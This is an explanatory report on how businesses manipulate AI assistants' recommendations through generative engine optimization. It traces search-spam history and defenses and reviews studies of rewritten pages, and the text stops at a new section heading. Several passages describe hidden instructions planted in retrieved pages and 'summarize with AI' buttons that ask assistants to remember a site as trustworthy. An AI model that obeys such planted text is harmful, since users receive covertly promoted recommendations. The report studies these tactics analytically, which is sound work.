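# How businesses manipulate AI assistants' recommendations, and what can be done about it

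## How an assistant comes to recommend a business

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude what to buy, whom to hire and where to eat. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of 1,437 US adults reported using AI to find information at least some of the time, and a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries in which 39% used it for product discovery and related tasks. For some thirty years, businesses have practised search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing a page or its surroundings so that it ranks higher in search results. As their customers turn to AI, businesses have also taken up generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing web content so that AI-written answers are more likely to use, cite or recommend it. Some vendors call this answer engine optimization.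 GEO ranges from honest changes, such as a restaurant correcting its opening hours, to fraud.

Early in 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to get AI assistants to repeat a false claim. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never happened. Some of the others on the list were real reporters who had given permission, and the rest were invented. Within a day Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews (the written summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

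Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that there was little or no search interest in the topic, so Germain's page had no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with a rival page about a later contest, but the assistant went on naming Germain. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that this was because a BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even if only to say that it was false.

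### From the question to the answer

A language model starts with the patterns it learned in training from a vast body of text. That text includes a lot about Walmart but nothing about journalists who eat hot dogs. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compares the model to a human expert, whose mind is harder to change on a familiar subject. PPC Land (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a client of the GEO firm First Page Sage that wanted ChatGPT to stop treating it as a company based in China. Major media had already covered the client's origins, and First Page Sage's chief executive, Evan Bailyn, conceded that his firm could not fight that coverage.

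An assistant can search the web when its training data is sparse or out of date. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. Google's AI features use a technique called query fan-out. Google engineer Nikola Todorovic explained in a podcast, as reported by Search Engine Journal, that the system splits a complex question into several searches, runs them in parallel and combines the results into one answer. A business may therefore be competing on a query that no customer typed. Training can also influence these queries. The search practitioner Suganthan found that the queries ChatGPT writes for product questions already contain brand names, which gives well-known brands an advantage.

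Retrieval is the step in which the assistant searches the web and receives pages or snippets to base its answer on. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own index, third-party search such as Bing, and licensed data providers. OpenAI also buys scraped Google results, according to court filings that PPC Land mentions. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems, and the August 2025 version of Google's *AI features and your website* tells site owners that there are no additional requirements for appearing in them. A page that does well in ordinary search therefore has an advantage. If a subject has almost no pages, which search specialists call a data void, the assistant can retrieve any page that matches. Such questions are common. Google has said that nobody had previously made roughly 15% of the searches in 2025, as BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* notes.

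Retrieval usually returns more than the model will use. The reranker is the component that orders the retrieved documents and decides which few the language model will read. Wen and colleagues describe a common design with two passes. A cheap first pass, by keywords for instance, gathers candidates. A second pass scores them more carefully, often by comparing numerical representations of the question and the text, and keeps the best *k*. If *q* is the question and *D* the documents already on the web, a business adds some text *b*, written to resemble the questions people ask, and some text *c*, written to change the answer once the model has it. The model then works from

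*C*(*q*) ⊆ Top-*k*(*q*; *D* ∪ {*b*, *c*}).

The business picks *b* to maximize its average similarity to the likely questions, and *c* to maximize the average gain in the product's place in the answer. Because the cutoff is hard, a page in position *k* + 1 contributes nothing, and a tiny gain in score can move a product from absent to prominent. Wen and colleagues ran a small test of how unstable the selection is, putting 30 pairs of equivalent but differently worded questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. On the Gemini models, the two questions in every pair produced different sets of cited sites. The test did not measure how often the recommendation itself changed.

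The model may not receive the full text even of a page that makes the cutoff. Suganthan, a practitioner, infers from ChatGPT's search requests that most of them return an excerpt of limited length, but OpenAI has not documented this. The model writes the answer from these excerpts and its training, then attaches links. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and Germain found that a linked page sometimes does not contain the information it is cited for.

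Assistant memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations, can affect both the search and the answer. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reports that ChatGPT may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a prompt into a search query. If a user's saved notes mention a vegan diet, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants when the user asks only for somewhere to eat.

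Outsiders can enter at nearly every one of these steps, and most of the entrances need nobody's permission.

| Step | How a business gets in | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Publishes text that crawlers collect before the next model's training | A web page or an account, and patience, since it controls neither the timing nor the selection |
| Search queries | Covers the many phrasings the assistant might search for | A web page |
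| Retrieval from the open web | Gets its own page indexed, or posts on a site that already ranks well | A web page, or an account on a forum or review site |
| Retrieval from licensed sources | Supplies content under an agreement, as some news publishers do | A contract |
| Reranking and excerpts | Writes passages that score as relevant to the question | A web page |
| The written answer | Puts claims, or hidden instructions, into the passages the model receives | A web page or an account |
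| Memory | Gets the user to click a link or button that carries an instruction to remember the business | A web page and one click |
| Model, ranking code, operator's own instructions | Changes the system directly | Access inside the AI company |

Companies have also tried to influence recommendations through an assistant's memory. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) describes website buttons labeled "summarize with AI" that also contained a hidden request for the assistant to remember the site as a trustworthy source.

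### Four things that can happen to a plumber

Reports of manipulated assistants often fail to distinguish between outcomes that a business would value very differently. In an invented example, the plumbing firm Harlow & Daughter in Easterby publishes a page about its emergency service, and a resident with a burst pipe asks an assistant for a good local plumber.

*Exposure* means that text from the page reaches the model, though the resident may see no trace of it. *Citation* means that the answer links to the page, perhaps as the source for typical call-out charges in Easterby, even if it recommends another firm. *Mention* means that the answer names Harlow & Daughter, possibly as the fourth of five firms or with a warning about poor reviews. The answer can name the firm without linking to the page, because the name could come from a newspaper's page or from training. *Endorsement*, which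 is what the firm wants, means that the answer recommends calling it.

Success rates mean little unless the reader knows which of these outcomes they count, and from what starting point. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports on a test with a made-up company that had no website, customers or history. Six of nine models recommended it 94% to 100% of the time when it was in the material they received. This shows how credulous the models were about that material, but the test did not measure how hard it is for a company to get into it. Most of the academic experiments have the same gap. Wen and colleagues found that the ones they surveyed assume the doctored text is already among the candidates, whereas a commercial firm has to get it there first.

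In the summer of 2026, the marketer Deana Burke tested the whole process with an invented deodorant brand, Morrowen. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* recounts that Burke gave the brand an $11.25 domain, a three-page website and one launch post on Substack, with no fake reviews. The first citation came after about three weeks. According to the vendor Dataiads, ChatGPT with browsing then named Morrowen first in all four answers to two very specific questions. On thirteen broader questions an established brand kept its lead, and Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen. Four answers are a tiny sample, but the pattern fits the hot dog example, in that cheap material influenced answers where few other pages addressed the question.

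### What a list of links does differently

People have tricked search engines for as long as search engines have existed. One difference with chatbots is that a business that gets into the answer shares the customer's attention with far fewer rivals. Il Post observes that a page of Google results has ten links, while a chatbot gives one answer.

The assistant also weighs the sources before the user sees an answer. Someone who reads on Germain's own website that Germain is the world's best at something will discount the claim. When an assistant repeats the claim, the user doesn't have that cue, and few people look for the source. BGR cites a Pew Research Center study in which users were about half as likely to click through when Google showed an AI summary. Although anyone can inspect a cited link, Wen and colleagues argue that users are still worse off than with search results, because the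 links show only the sources the system selected and users cannot see what it left out or why. Asking again does not reliably help. In a second study that ConsumerAffairs reports, covering 11,573 AI answers, roughly half of the recommended brands changed on several major platforms when researchers repeated a question.

When Wen and colleagues searched Google for moisturizing skincare, sponsored placements dominated the top of the page, and each one carried an advertising label. GEO promotion reaches the assistant inside reviews, forum threads and articles, and the assistant presents it as a reason to buy. No label appears because nobody paid the assistant's operator for the placement, and the operator may not know the promotion is there.

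### A working definition of manipulation

None of this makes GEO wrongful in itself. Aleyda Solis, who runs an SEO agency, complained that the Wall Street Journal investigation had failed to separate people who help a brand appear where it deserves to from those who promote undeserving brands. But merit is an awkward test, because a plumber's skill doesn't determine whether they fake reviews or describe themselves accurately. Wen and colleagues argue that honest and malicious practitioners both pursue visibility and differ in whether they hold themselves to truthful, verifiable content.

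This report likewise says that a business manipulates an assistant when it tries to win a recommendation by supplying false evidence, disguising where evidence came from, or slipping in instructions in place of evidence. The faked reviews are therefore manipulation, even if the plumber is good. The firm that carefully wrote an accurate page to match what people ask did not manipulate the assistant.

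Some common practices are hard to place on either side of this line. According to an Atlantic report that Il Post summarizes, Shopify has published at least 60 lists of the best e-commerce platforms, each with Shopify in first place, and the project-management company ClickUp has published almost 300 rankings of its own. The companies don't disguise their authorship, since their names are on the pages, but an assistant can repeat a ranking without saying who wrote it.

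### The trade in AI visibility

Large companies buy GEO openly. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, had more than 700 enterprise customers in February 2026, including Target, Walmart and U.S. Bank, and worked with a tenth of the Fortune 500 (Lazarus, 2026, *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*, Fortune). Little-known firms buy it too. Many of Bailyn's clients are mid-sized makers of specialized goods such as industrial fittings and hot tubs, where the thin knowledge Koudas describes helps the seller.

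Businesses first pay for measurement. Profound's software tracks how AI models describe and recommend brands across millions of prompts and compares the results with those of competitors. Vendors then use these findings to decide what to write and where to place it, and measure again. Profound also sells software agents that generate and distribute marketing copy. Bailyn's firm places statements about a client's authority on at least ten websites, most of which typically belong to other clients. By the definition above, this is manipulation when the sites appear independent, and it is sold in the same market as the measurement software.

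Nobody has published a reliable total for what businesses spend to influence AI assistants' recommendations. Digiday's *Marketers shift growing shares of search spending to GEO* (March 2026) found marketers moving money within their search budgets more than adding to them, but its source at the agency VML gave no figures. Prices give some idea of the spending. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026), an article on a public-relations trade site, reports that agencies charge from $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month, and that tracking tools cost from $29 to over $1,000. Investment figures are easier to find. Profound raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its February valuation, bringing its total funding to more than $335 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility*). Adobe completed its purchase of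 the SEO company Semrush in April.

Demand for AI visibility services rests on traffic that is growing fast from a low base. By September 2025, chatbots were sending people to websites more than 230 million times a month, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Similarweb data reported by PPC Land. It is less clear whether the services are worth their fees. Profound says its customers have raised their visibility within weeks, but it sells the service and has an interest in saying so. The founder of Lorelight, a rival tracking tool, closed it in October 2025 after concluding that the brands assistants favoured had done what good SEO and brand-building always required. In a survey of more than 500 marketing leaders by the software vendor Typeface, many were using tactics they called overhyped, and 62% said brands were sacrificing content quality for AI citations (Rijo, 2026, *49%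 of marketers plan to deprioritize SEO, Typeface survey finds*).

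## How search engines were spammed and how they fought back

Search spam is the use of techniques meant to deceive users or to push content higher in search results than it merits. It exists because search engines can't measure merit directly and instead rank pages by signals that usually accompany it, such as the words on a page or the links from other sites. Once a signal brings in customers, somebody finds an easy way to fake it, and the search engine has to discount that signal or find another that is harder to fake.

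### Stuffed and cloaked pages

The search engines of the 1990s listed the words on each page and ranked pages largely by where and how often the words of the query appeared. *Link Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a shirt seller who adds the word "movie" to a page thousands of times, in the same color as the background. Visitors don't see the added words, but the search engine treats the page as an important one about movies. This technique is called keyword stuffing. If it isn't enough, the seller can search for "movie", copy the text of the top result and hide it in the shirt page too. According to the textbook, such tricks made early search engines almost useless.

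Cloaking hides the deception better. Search engines collect pages with a program called a crawler, which normally identifies itself when it requests a page. A cloaking site sends the crawler a page written to rank well and sends human visitors something else, often an advertisement. A search engine can catch this by requesting the page twice, once openly and once disguised as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results, but this doubles the work for every page it checks.

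Both tricks exploit the same weakness, which is that the search engine believed what a page's owner wrote about the page.

### What a link farm earns

Google, founded in 1998, relied more on what other people's pages implied. It described a page partly by the words that other sites used when they linked to it, and it measured a page's importance with a score called PageRank, named after the co-founder Larry Page. A page is important, on this measure, if important pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page *p* as

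*r*(*p*) = *α* · Σ *r*(*q*)/*ω*(*q*) + (1 − *α*)/*N*.

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, *ω*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor *α* is usually 0.85. With that value, a page's PageRank is the share of time a person would spend on it if they followed a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%. The scores therefore add up to 1, and the average page scores 1/*N*.

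If Google had only counted links, the shirt seller could have raised the shop's ranking by making a million pages that linked to it. Under PageRank those pages have little score to pass on, because nobody links to them. But the last term of the formula gives every page a small score, and a link farm collects those small scores in one place.

In the standard farm, *m* supporting pages all link to one target page and to nothing else, and the target links back to each of them. The spammer also plants some links on pages that belong to other people, for instance in blog comments. Let *x* be the score that arrives at the target through those outside links, after damping, and let *y* be the target's total score. Each supporting page then scores *αy*/*m* + (1 − *α*)/*N*, and it passes a fraction *α* of that back to the target. Leaving out the target's own tiny share of the random jumps,

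*y* = *x* + *αm*[*αy*/*m* + (1 − *α*)/*N*] = *x* + *α*²*y* + *α*(1 − *α*)*m*/*N*,

and solving for *y* gives

*y* = *x*/(1 − *α*²) + [*α*/(1 + *α*)] · *m*/*N*.

With *α* = 0.85, this is *y* = 3.6*x* + 0.46*m*/*N*. The 3.6 comes from the loop between the target and its supporting pages. Score that leaves the target comes back after two links and loses 15% at each, so about 72% of it returns, then 72% of that, and so on. Adding these returns to the original score gives 3.6 times the original. Outside links therefore add 3.6 times as much score to a page with a farm as to a page without one. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) measures the outside score before damping, so its multiplier is 3.06. Each extra farm page adds 0.46/*N*, a little under half the score of an average page. A farm of 1,000 pages lifts its target to about 460 times the average even if the outside links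 contribute almost nothing.

That is less than it sounds, because the average web page is very obscure. According to the textbook, link spam can raise a page from the bottom to the middle of the ranking but can hardly ever put it near the top. Farms also cost money, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that registration fees, hosting, hardware and labor limit the size of any one farm. They prove that no other arrangement of the same pages does better for a single target.

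Spammers could get around the ceiling by cooperating. Suppose two of them own 1,000 pages each. If their target pages link to each other and drop their links back to the supporting pages, both targets rise from 460 to about 850 times the average, according to the formulas in *Link Spam Alliances*, without either spammer building another page. Search engines looked for link patterns typical of farms and removed the farms they found. Spammers then built farms with different patterns.

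### Trust from 178 websites

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so nobody has to find the farms. People inspect a small set of sites and keep as seeds only those they are sure are good. The calculation is then the same as PageRank's except for how it distributes the 15% of the total score that doesn't come from links. PageRank gives every page an equal share of it, (1 − *α*)/*N*, while TrustRank divides it among the seeds only.

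A farm's supporting pages no longer receive anything just for existing, so the term 0.46*m*/*N* disappears from the equations above and a spammer gains nothing by adding pages. This leaves 3.6*x*, where *x* is now the trust that leaks in from outside. The farm can still amplify the trust it gets from a stolen link on a trusted site, but it can't create trust of its own.

To test the method, the researchers used 31 million websites that AltaVista, then a major search engine, had collected by August 2003. To find seeds, they listed sites from which chains of links led to many others. Spammers had filled the top of that list with copies of a well-known web directory, so the researchers kept only sites that appeared in a major directory. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 that were clearly controlled by a government body, a university, a company or a similar institution.

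Gyöngyi then graded a sample of 1,000 other sites, 748 of which proved usable. The researchers had sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, with the highest-ranked sites in the first. Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. It would have been better for someone other than an author to do the grading, but the researchers could find no search-engine expert with weeks to spare.

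TrustRank puts honest new sites at a disadvantage. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gives them all a score of zero, whether they are good or bad. Sites on subjects that the seeds cover thinly also receive less trust. *Topical TrustRank* corrects for this by splitting the seeds by subject, which reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with the original method.

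Spammers can also trick a trusted site into linking to them, and Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A spammer can post links on a respectable but unmoderated message board. A spammer can also build a "honey pot", a page that has something useful on it, such as a copy of software documentation, along with hidden links to the spam. People who link to the documentation also pass their trust to the spam.

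### Links that stopped counting

Blog comments were the easiest way for a spammer to get links from other sites. In January 2005 Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced that links labeled "nofollow" would earn a site no credit in its rankings. Blogging software could add the label to every link in a comment automatically. Yahoo promised to support it within weeks and Microsoft's MSN later that year, according to *Nofollow tag* (2005) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper.

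The programmer Simon Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, welcomed an official way of "fighting the economics of comment spam", but he also repeated the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an undefended site. A program can post a million comments for almost nothing, so a spammer profits even if only a few blogs don't use nofollow. Fourteen years later Google turned off the comments on its own blog, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) observed that nofollow had not made them any more useful.

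So nofollow protected search rankings better than it protected blogs. It protects AI assistants even less, because it only cancels the ranking credit a link would pass on. The comment's text stays on the page, and an assistant that retrieves the page can read it.

### Punishing the site

When a search engine discounts a spam link, the spammer loses only the effort of placing it. Google also punished whole sites, and in February 2006 it removed BMW's German website from its results. BMW had built pages crammed with phrases such as the German for "used car". Google's crawler read these pages, but they redirected human visitors to a different page. BMW took the pages down, and Google restored the site within days. The penalty worked because BMW couldn't abandon its name and start again under another, whereas an anonymous spammer could have quickly moved to a new domain.

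Google did less well five years later with the American retailer J.C. Penney. In February 2011 a New York Times investigation found that Penney had ranked at or near the top for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs" for months, including the Christmas season. Some 2,000 pages across the web, one of them on a site about nuclear engineering, linked to Penney using phrases like these as the link text. Penney denied having authorized the links and dismissed its search consultants. Google's staff then demoted the site by hand, and for one luggage search it fell from first place to 71st in about two hours. But Google acted only after a newspaper pointed out the problem, and by then Penney had made its Christmas sales. Even a severe penalty does little to deter a firm that expects to profit for a season before anyone notices.

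Later that month Google began to automate such judgments. Its Panda update targeted content farms, companies that commissioned huge numbers of shallow articles on whatever people were searching for. These articles had no hidden text and often no false statements, so they passed the older tests. Google asked people to rate sites for quality and trustworthiness, then trained software to predict the ratings. By Google's own count, Panda noticeably changed the results of nearly 12% of US searches. Enough thin pages could also lower the rankings of good pages on the same site.

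Penguin followed in April 2012, demoting sites that appeared to have bought or arranged links to themselves. It affected about 3% of searches in English. Many businesses that had bought links for years then paid to have them removed.

### Sabotage with bad links

Because Penguin made bad links hurt a site's ranking, a business could buy bad links to a competitor's site, a tactic SEO practitioners call negative SEO. Google had once told site owners that there was almost nothing a competitor could do to harm their ranking, but by 2012 it said only that it worked hard to prevent such harm. In October 2012 it introduced the disavow tool, which lets site owners submit a list of incoming links for Google to ignore.

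It is hard to say how often sabotage succeeded, because a site that loses its ranking after buying links has an incentive to blame a rival. The tool also required victims to find the links, judge which were harmful and submit a list. In 2016 Google changed Penguin so that it mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the whole site they pointed to.

This removed most of the motive for sabotage, since a rival gains nothing by buying links that Google ignores. It also removed much of the deterrent, because a business that buys links now risks little more than their price unless a Google employee intervenes. There is no obvious way to deter spam without encouraging sabotage, because a search engine would need to know who paid for the links, and the links don't reveal that. An AI company that wanted to punish businesses for planted praise would have the same difficulty.

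### Borrowed reputations

As Google came to rely on the reputation of whole sites, spammers looked for ways to exploit reputations that others had built. Google (2024) announced three new rules in March of that year, and two of them target this practice. *Expired domain abuse* means buying a lapsed web address for the reputation its last owner earned. Google's example is a former medical site that now carries casino pages. *Site reputation abuse* means publishing a third party's pages on an established site, with little oversight from that site, to exploit its ranking. A typical case would be a newspaper that lets an outside company run a section of coupons or loan reviews under the newspaper's name.

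The third rule, against *scaled content abuse*, covers mass-producing pages that are meant mainly to manipulate rankings and offer readers little or nothing. The old rule applied to automatically generated text. Google explained that it could no longer always tell whether software alone had written a poor page. The new rule applies whether people, a language model, or both wrote the pages.

Publishers objected to Google's rule on site reputation, especially after November 2024, when Google decided that a publisher's involvement would no longer exempt such pages. News organizations have lost much of their advertising income, and many had come to depend on shopping and coupon sections run with commercial partners. They complained that Google was punishing a legitimate business. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires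 the largest platforms to be fair to the businesses that depend on them. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news sites for a common and lawful way of earning money. Google called the inquiry misguided and said the rule protects users from companies that pay to use a publisher's reputation.

A reader who trusts a newspaper's loan reviews because of its reporting is misled if the newsroom had nothing to do with them. But a partner's pages can be good, and whether a page breaks the rule depends on why it was published, which Google has to guess. Google also competes for advertising with the publishers it is judging, which makes its guesses harder to accept.

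Google's practice of giving notice before it enforces a rule causes less argument, and it works on owners who want to keep their sites. Google gave publishers two months' notice of the rule on site reputation. Its *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), published in April, set June 15 as the date for enforcing a rule against sites that stop visitors from returning to the previous page. It also pointed out that the offending code sometimes comes from an advertising platform or a software library, so owners may be breaking the rule without knowing it.

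### Which defenses lasted

The most dependable defense has been to stop counting the signals that spammers exploit. Google could ignore links in blog comments without knowing who had posted them or why. The drawback is that a sincere recommendation in a blog comment now counts for as little as a spammer's.

Search engines fought spam by making it more expensive, which worked until the costs fell. Keyword stuffing took a few minutes of typing, while a link farm required registering and hosting hundreds of pages, which some spammers couldn't afford. Hosting has since become cheap, and language models can fill the pages for almost nothing.

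Penalties work on businesses that have a reputation to lose. BMW gave in within days, but a threat to remove the cheap website of Burke's invented deodorant brand would not have worried anyone.

No defense has reliably distinguished paid endorsements from sincere ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues noted in 2004 that sites linking to one another may share an interest or may be conspiring, and that the links look the same either way. Spammers who place their content on a reputable site exploit this, because the site's reputation is genuine.

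### Old tricks against new systems

AI assistants that search the web inherit many of these defenses. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they work. The researchers ran 11,800 Google searches, some for popular topics and some for illegal goods and services, and used detection software to find spam in the top 50 results of each. From the 1,602 results the software flagged, they chose 1,000, with 200 for each of five tricks: keyword stuffing, cloaking, link farms, redirection and semantic confusion. In redirection, the spammer exploits a flaw in a reputable site so that it forwards visitors elsewhere. Semantic confusion mixes an illicit promotion into respectable text copied from another source.

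They then entered each search three times into nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and checked whether the answer linked to the spam page, which this report calls citation. The systems blocked 99.78% of the attempts. On average, 15.7% failed because the system ran no search. Of the rest, 98.2% failed because the spam page was not among the retrieved results, and 85.2% of those still left failed because the answer didn't cite the page. Keyword stuffing never succeeded on any system. Semantic confusion did best, especially on Komo, a small AI search engine, where its success rate, inferred from the figures, was about 4.5%.

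These numbers don't show that the systems recognized spam. ChatGPT had a perfect record largely because it ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. It refused about 30% of those on safety grounds and misread the other 70% as statements that needed no search. Rewriting the queries also helped by accident, because the spammers had tuned each page to an exact phrase and a small change of wording was enough to miss it. When Chen and colleagues sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. The test started from pages that had already succeeded on Google, so any system with a different index was likely to do better on them than Google had. Many of the queries also concerned illegal goods, which models avoid for other reasons, so they would be less likely to screen out a plumber's exaggerated web page.

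In the second half of the study, the researchers tested newer tricks. They built 450 small websites, each promoting an invented brand of the same kind of product, and divided them into nine groups of 50. One group was left plain, one used semantic confusion, and each of the other seven used a technique meant to suit AI systems. The researchers then asked each AI system for product recommendations ten times, telling it to search only the domain that hosted the test sites. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites, which left seven systems. If the technique made no difference, each group would supply about 11% of the test pages that a system retrieved.

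| Group | What the researchers changed | Median share of retrieved test pages | Range over seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented text | Halved the length of paragraphs | 29% | 10–65% |
| Rewritten-query stuffing | Added the queries that the system was likely to write | 22% | 8–27% |
| Plain | Nothing | 9% | 0–20% |
| Nested structure | Added a layer of subheadings | 8% | 0–27% |
| Question and answer | Put a question before each paragraph | 7% | 0–14% |
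| Multimedia | Doubled the number of images | 7% | 4–9% |
| Internal links | Linked the 50 sites to one another | 5% | 2–10% |
| Relevance | Cut side matter and described the product more fully | 5% | 0–11% |
| Semantic confusion | Inserted a promotion into a news story | 0% | 0–3% |

Sites with short paragraphs got more than twice the share of the plain sites in five of the seven systems, and sites that guessed the rewritten queries did so in four. The other five techniques had a lower median share than doing nothing. That doesn't prove they are useless, because the shares must add up to 100%, so the success of the first two techniques lowered the share of every other site.

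*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the language model succeeds where older search spam fails. The study supports this only in part. The old tricks competed with the whole web, while the new ones competed only with one another on a domain that held nothing else, so the study doesn't show how often a page with short paragraphs would beat an established brand. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5. Semantic confusion allows a fairer comparison because it was tested in both halves of the study. It was the most successful of the old tricks but came last when tested against the new ones.

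For businesses that want to be recommended, it may matter more that most of the systems drew more heavily than Google did on highly ranked domains. ChatGPT's share of links to such sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. Chen and colleagues warn that this rewards spammers who get their content onto a reputable site, for example through a comment. Search engines had the same problem with spammers borrowing a site's reputation.

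The most successful of the new techniques, halving the length of a paragraph, is hard to call spam because it deceives nobody and many editors would recommend it. As Li and colleagues point out, a page rewritten to suit a model may contain no false statement and no hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for either will let it through.

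## Rewriting pages so that a model favours them

The simplest way for a business to influence an assistant is to reword its own page. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and reported the first large test of the practice. Vendors still quote the paper's main result, that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by up to 40%.

The researchers collected 10,000 questions and kept 1,000 for the final test. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting. Three added material (statistics, quotations or citations of credible sources). Five changed the style, making the page more authoritative, more fluent, simpler,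 more technical or richer in unusual words. The ninth was keyword stuffing. Only a tenth of the questions were ones people ask when they want to buy or do something, and most sought information.

### Counting a page's words in the answer

A page in a list of links has a rank, but a page cited in a written answer may have supplied half a sentence or most of the text. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measured visibility by a position-adjusted word count. For a source *c*, it is

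visibility(*c*) = Σ |*s*| · *e*^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) ÷ Σ |*s*|.

The first sum runs over the sentences that cite *c*, and the second over all *n* sentences in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence and pos(*s*) is its position, so later sentences count for less. Sources cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

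Suppose a resident of Easterby asks what an emergency plumber costs, and the answer has three sentences, each citing a different source. The last column shows what happens if Harlow & Daughter rewrites its page and the model then devotes 40 words to it instead of 20.

| Source, in order of appearance | Words | Weight | Weighted words | Share | Share after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 20 | 0.72 | 14.3 | 36.5% | 28.9% |
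| Harlow & Daughter | 20 | 0.51 | 10.3 | 26.1% | 41.4% |
| Trade directory | 40 | 0.37 | 14.7 | 37.4% | 29.7% |

The firm's visibility has risen by 59%, and the other two sources have lost visibility although their pages haven't changed. But the firm is still the second source cited, and the extra 20 words could be a warning about its prices rather than an endorsement.

In the experiment, an untouched page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the "up to 40%" figure. Statistics raised it to 25.2%, better fluency to 24.7% and citations to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, warns against taking the 41% to mean that a page will gain readers or is more likely to be retrieved.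 Every page in the test was already among the five that the model received. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried their methods on Perplexity, quotations raised visibility by about a fifth, but according to Martinez the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

Another problem with the result for statistics is that the method did not require the numbers to be true. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model added a claim to a page about robots at work that robotic involvement had risen by "a staggering 70%", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, later used the method on 80 product descriptions. The method's instructions allow hypothetical data, and software that compared the rewritten descriptions with the products' specifications flagged all 80 for unsupported numbers.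 A business that publishes such figures is supplying false evidence, so an honest business may not be able to achieve the full gain from statistics.

### Places instead of words

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a rewritten page moves up the order in which the answer cites its sources, which is closer to what a seller cares about. A page that goes from the fourth citation to the second gains two places. Harlow & Daughter gained nothing by this measure in the example above.

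The researchers assembled about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents for two tasks. In product recommendation, the model receives up to ten descriptions of retail goods, video games or books and recommends the best five. In question answering, it answers from web pages, news reports or arguments in a debate. The researchers tested most of Aggarwal's rewrites and added two of their own. One combined the earlier styles, and the other put a short summary for language models at the top of the page.

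With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 tests showed a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendation and all from the two new methods. The summary did best, raising retail products by an average of 0.36 places, but it left 61% of them where they were and lowered 13%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite produced a significant gain, and most lowered retail products.

The order in which the model received the documents mattered far more than rewriting them. Moving an unchanged retail description to the top of the list given to GPT-4o mini raised its ranking by 2.77 places on average, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gain was 1.61 places. Sellers can't set this order directly, but ordinary SEO may influence it if the list follows the search ranking.

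Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal to the choice of measure, which is plausible, since the plumbing example shows that a page can get more words in the answer without moving up. They also argue that Aggarwal's own figures support them, because scores fall when the word count is adjusted for position. That argument is weak, because the scores for untouched pages fall too. The adjustment lowers the score for quotations from 27.8 to 27.2 and the score for untouched pages from 19.5 to 19.3, so the gain shrinks only from 43% to 41%.

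### When the rivals rewrite too

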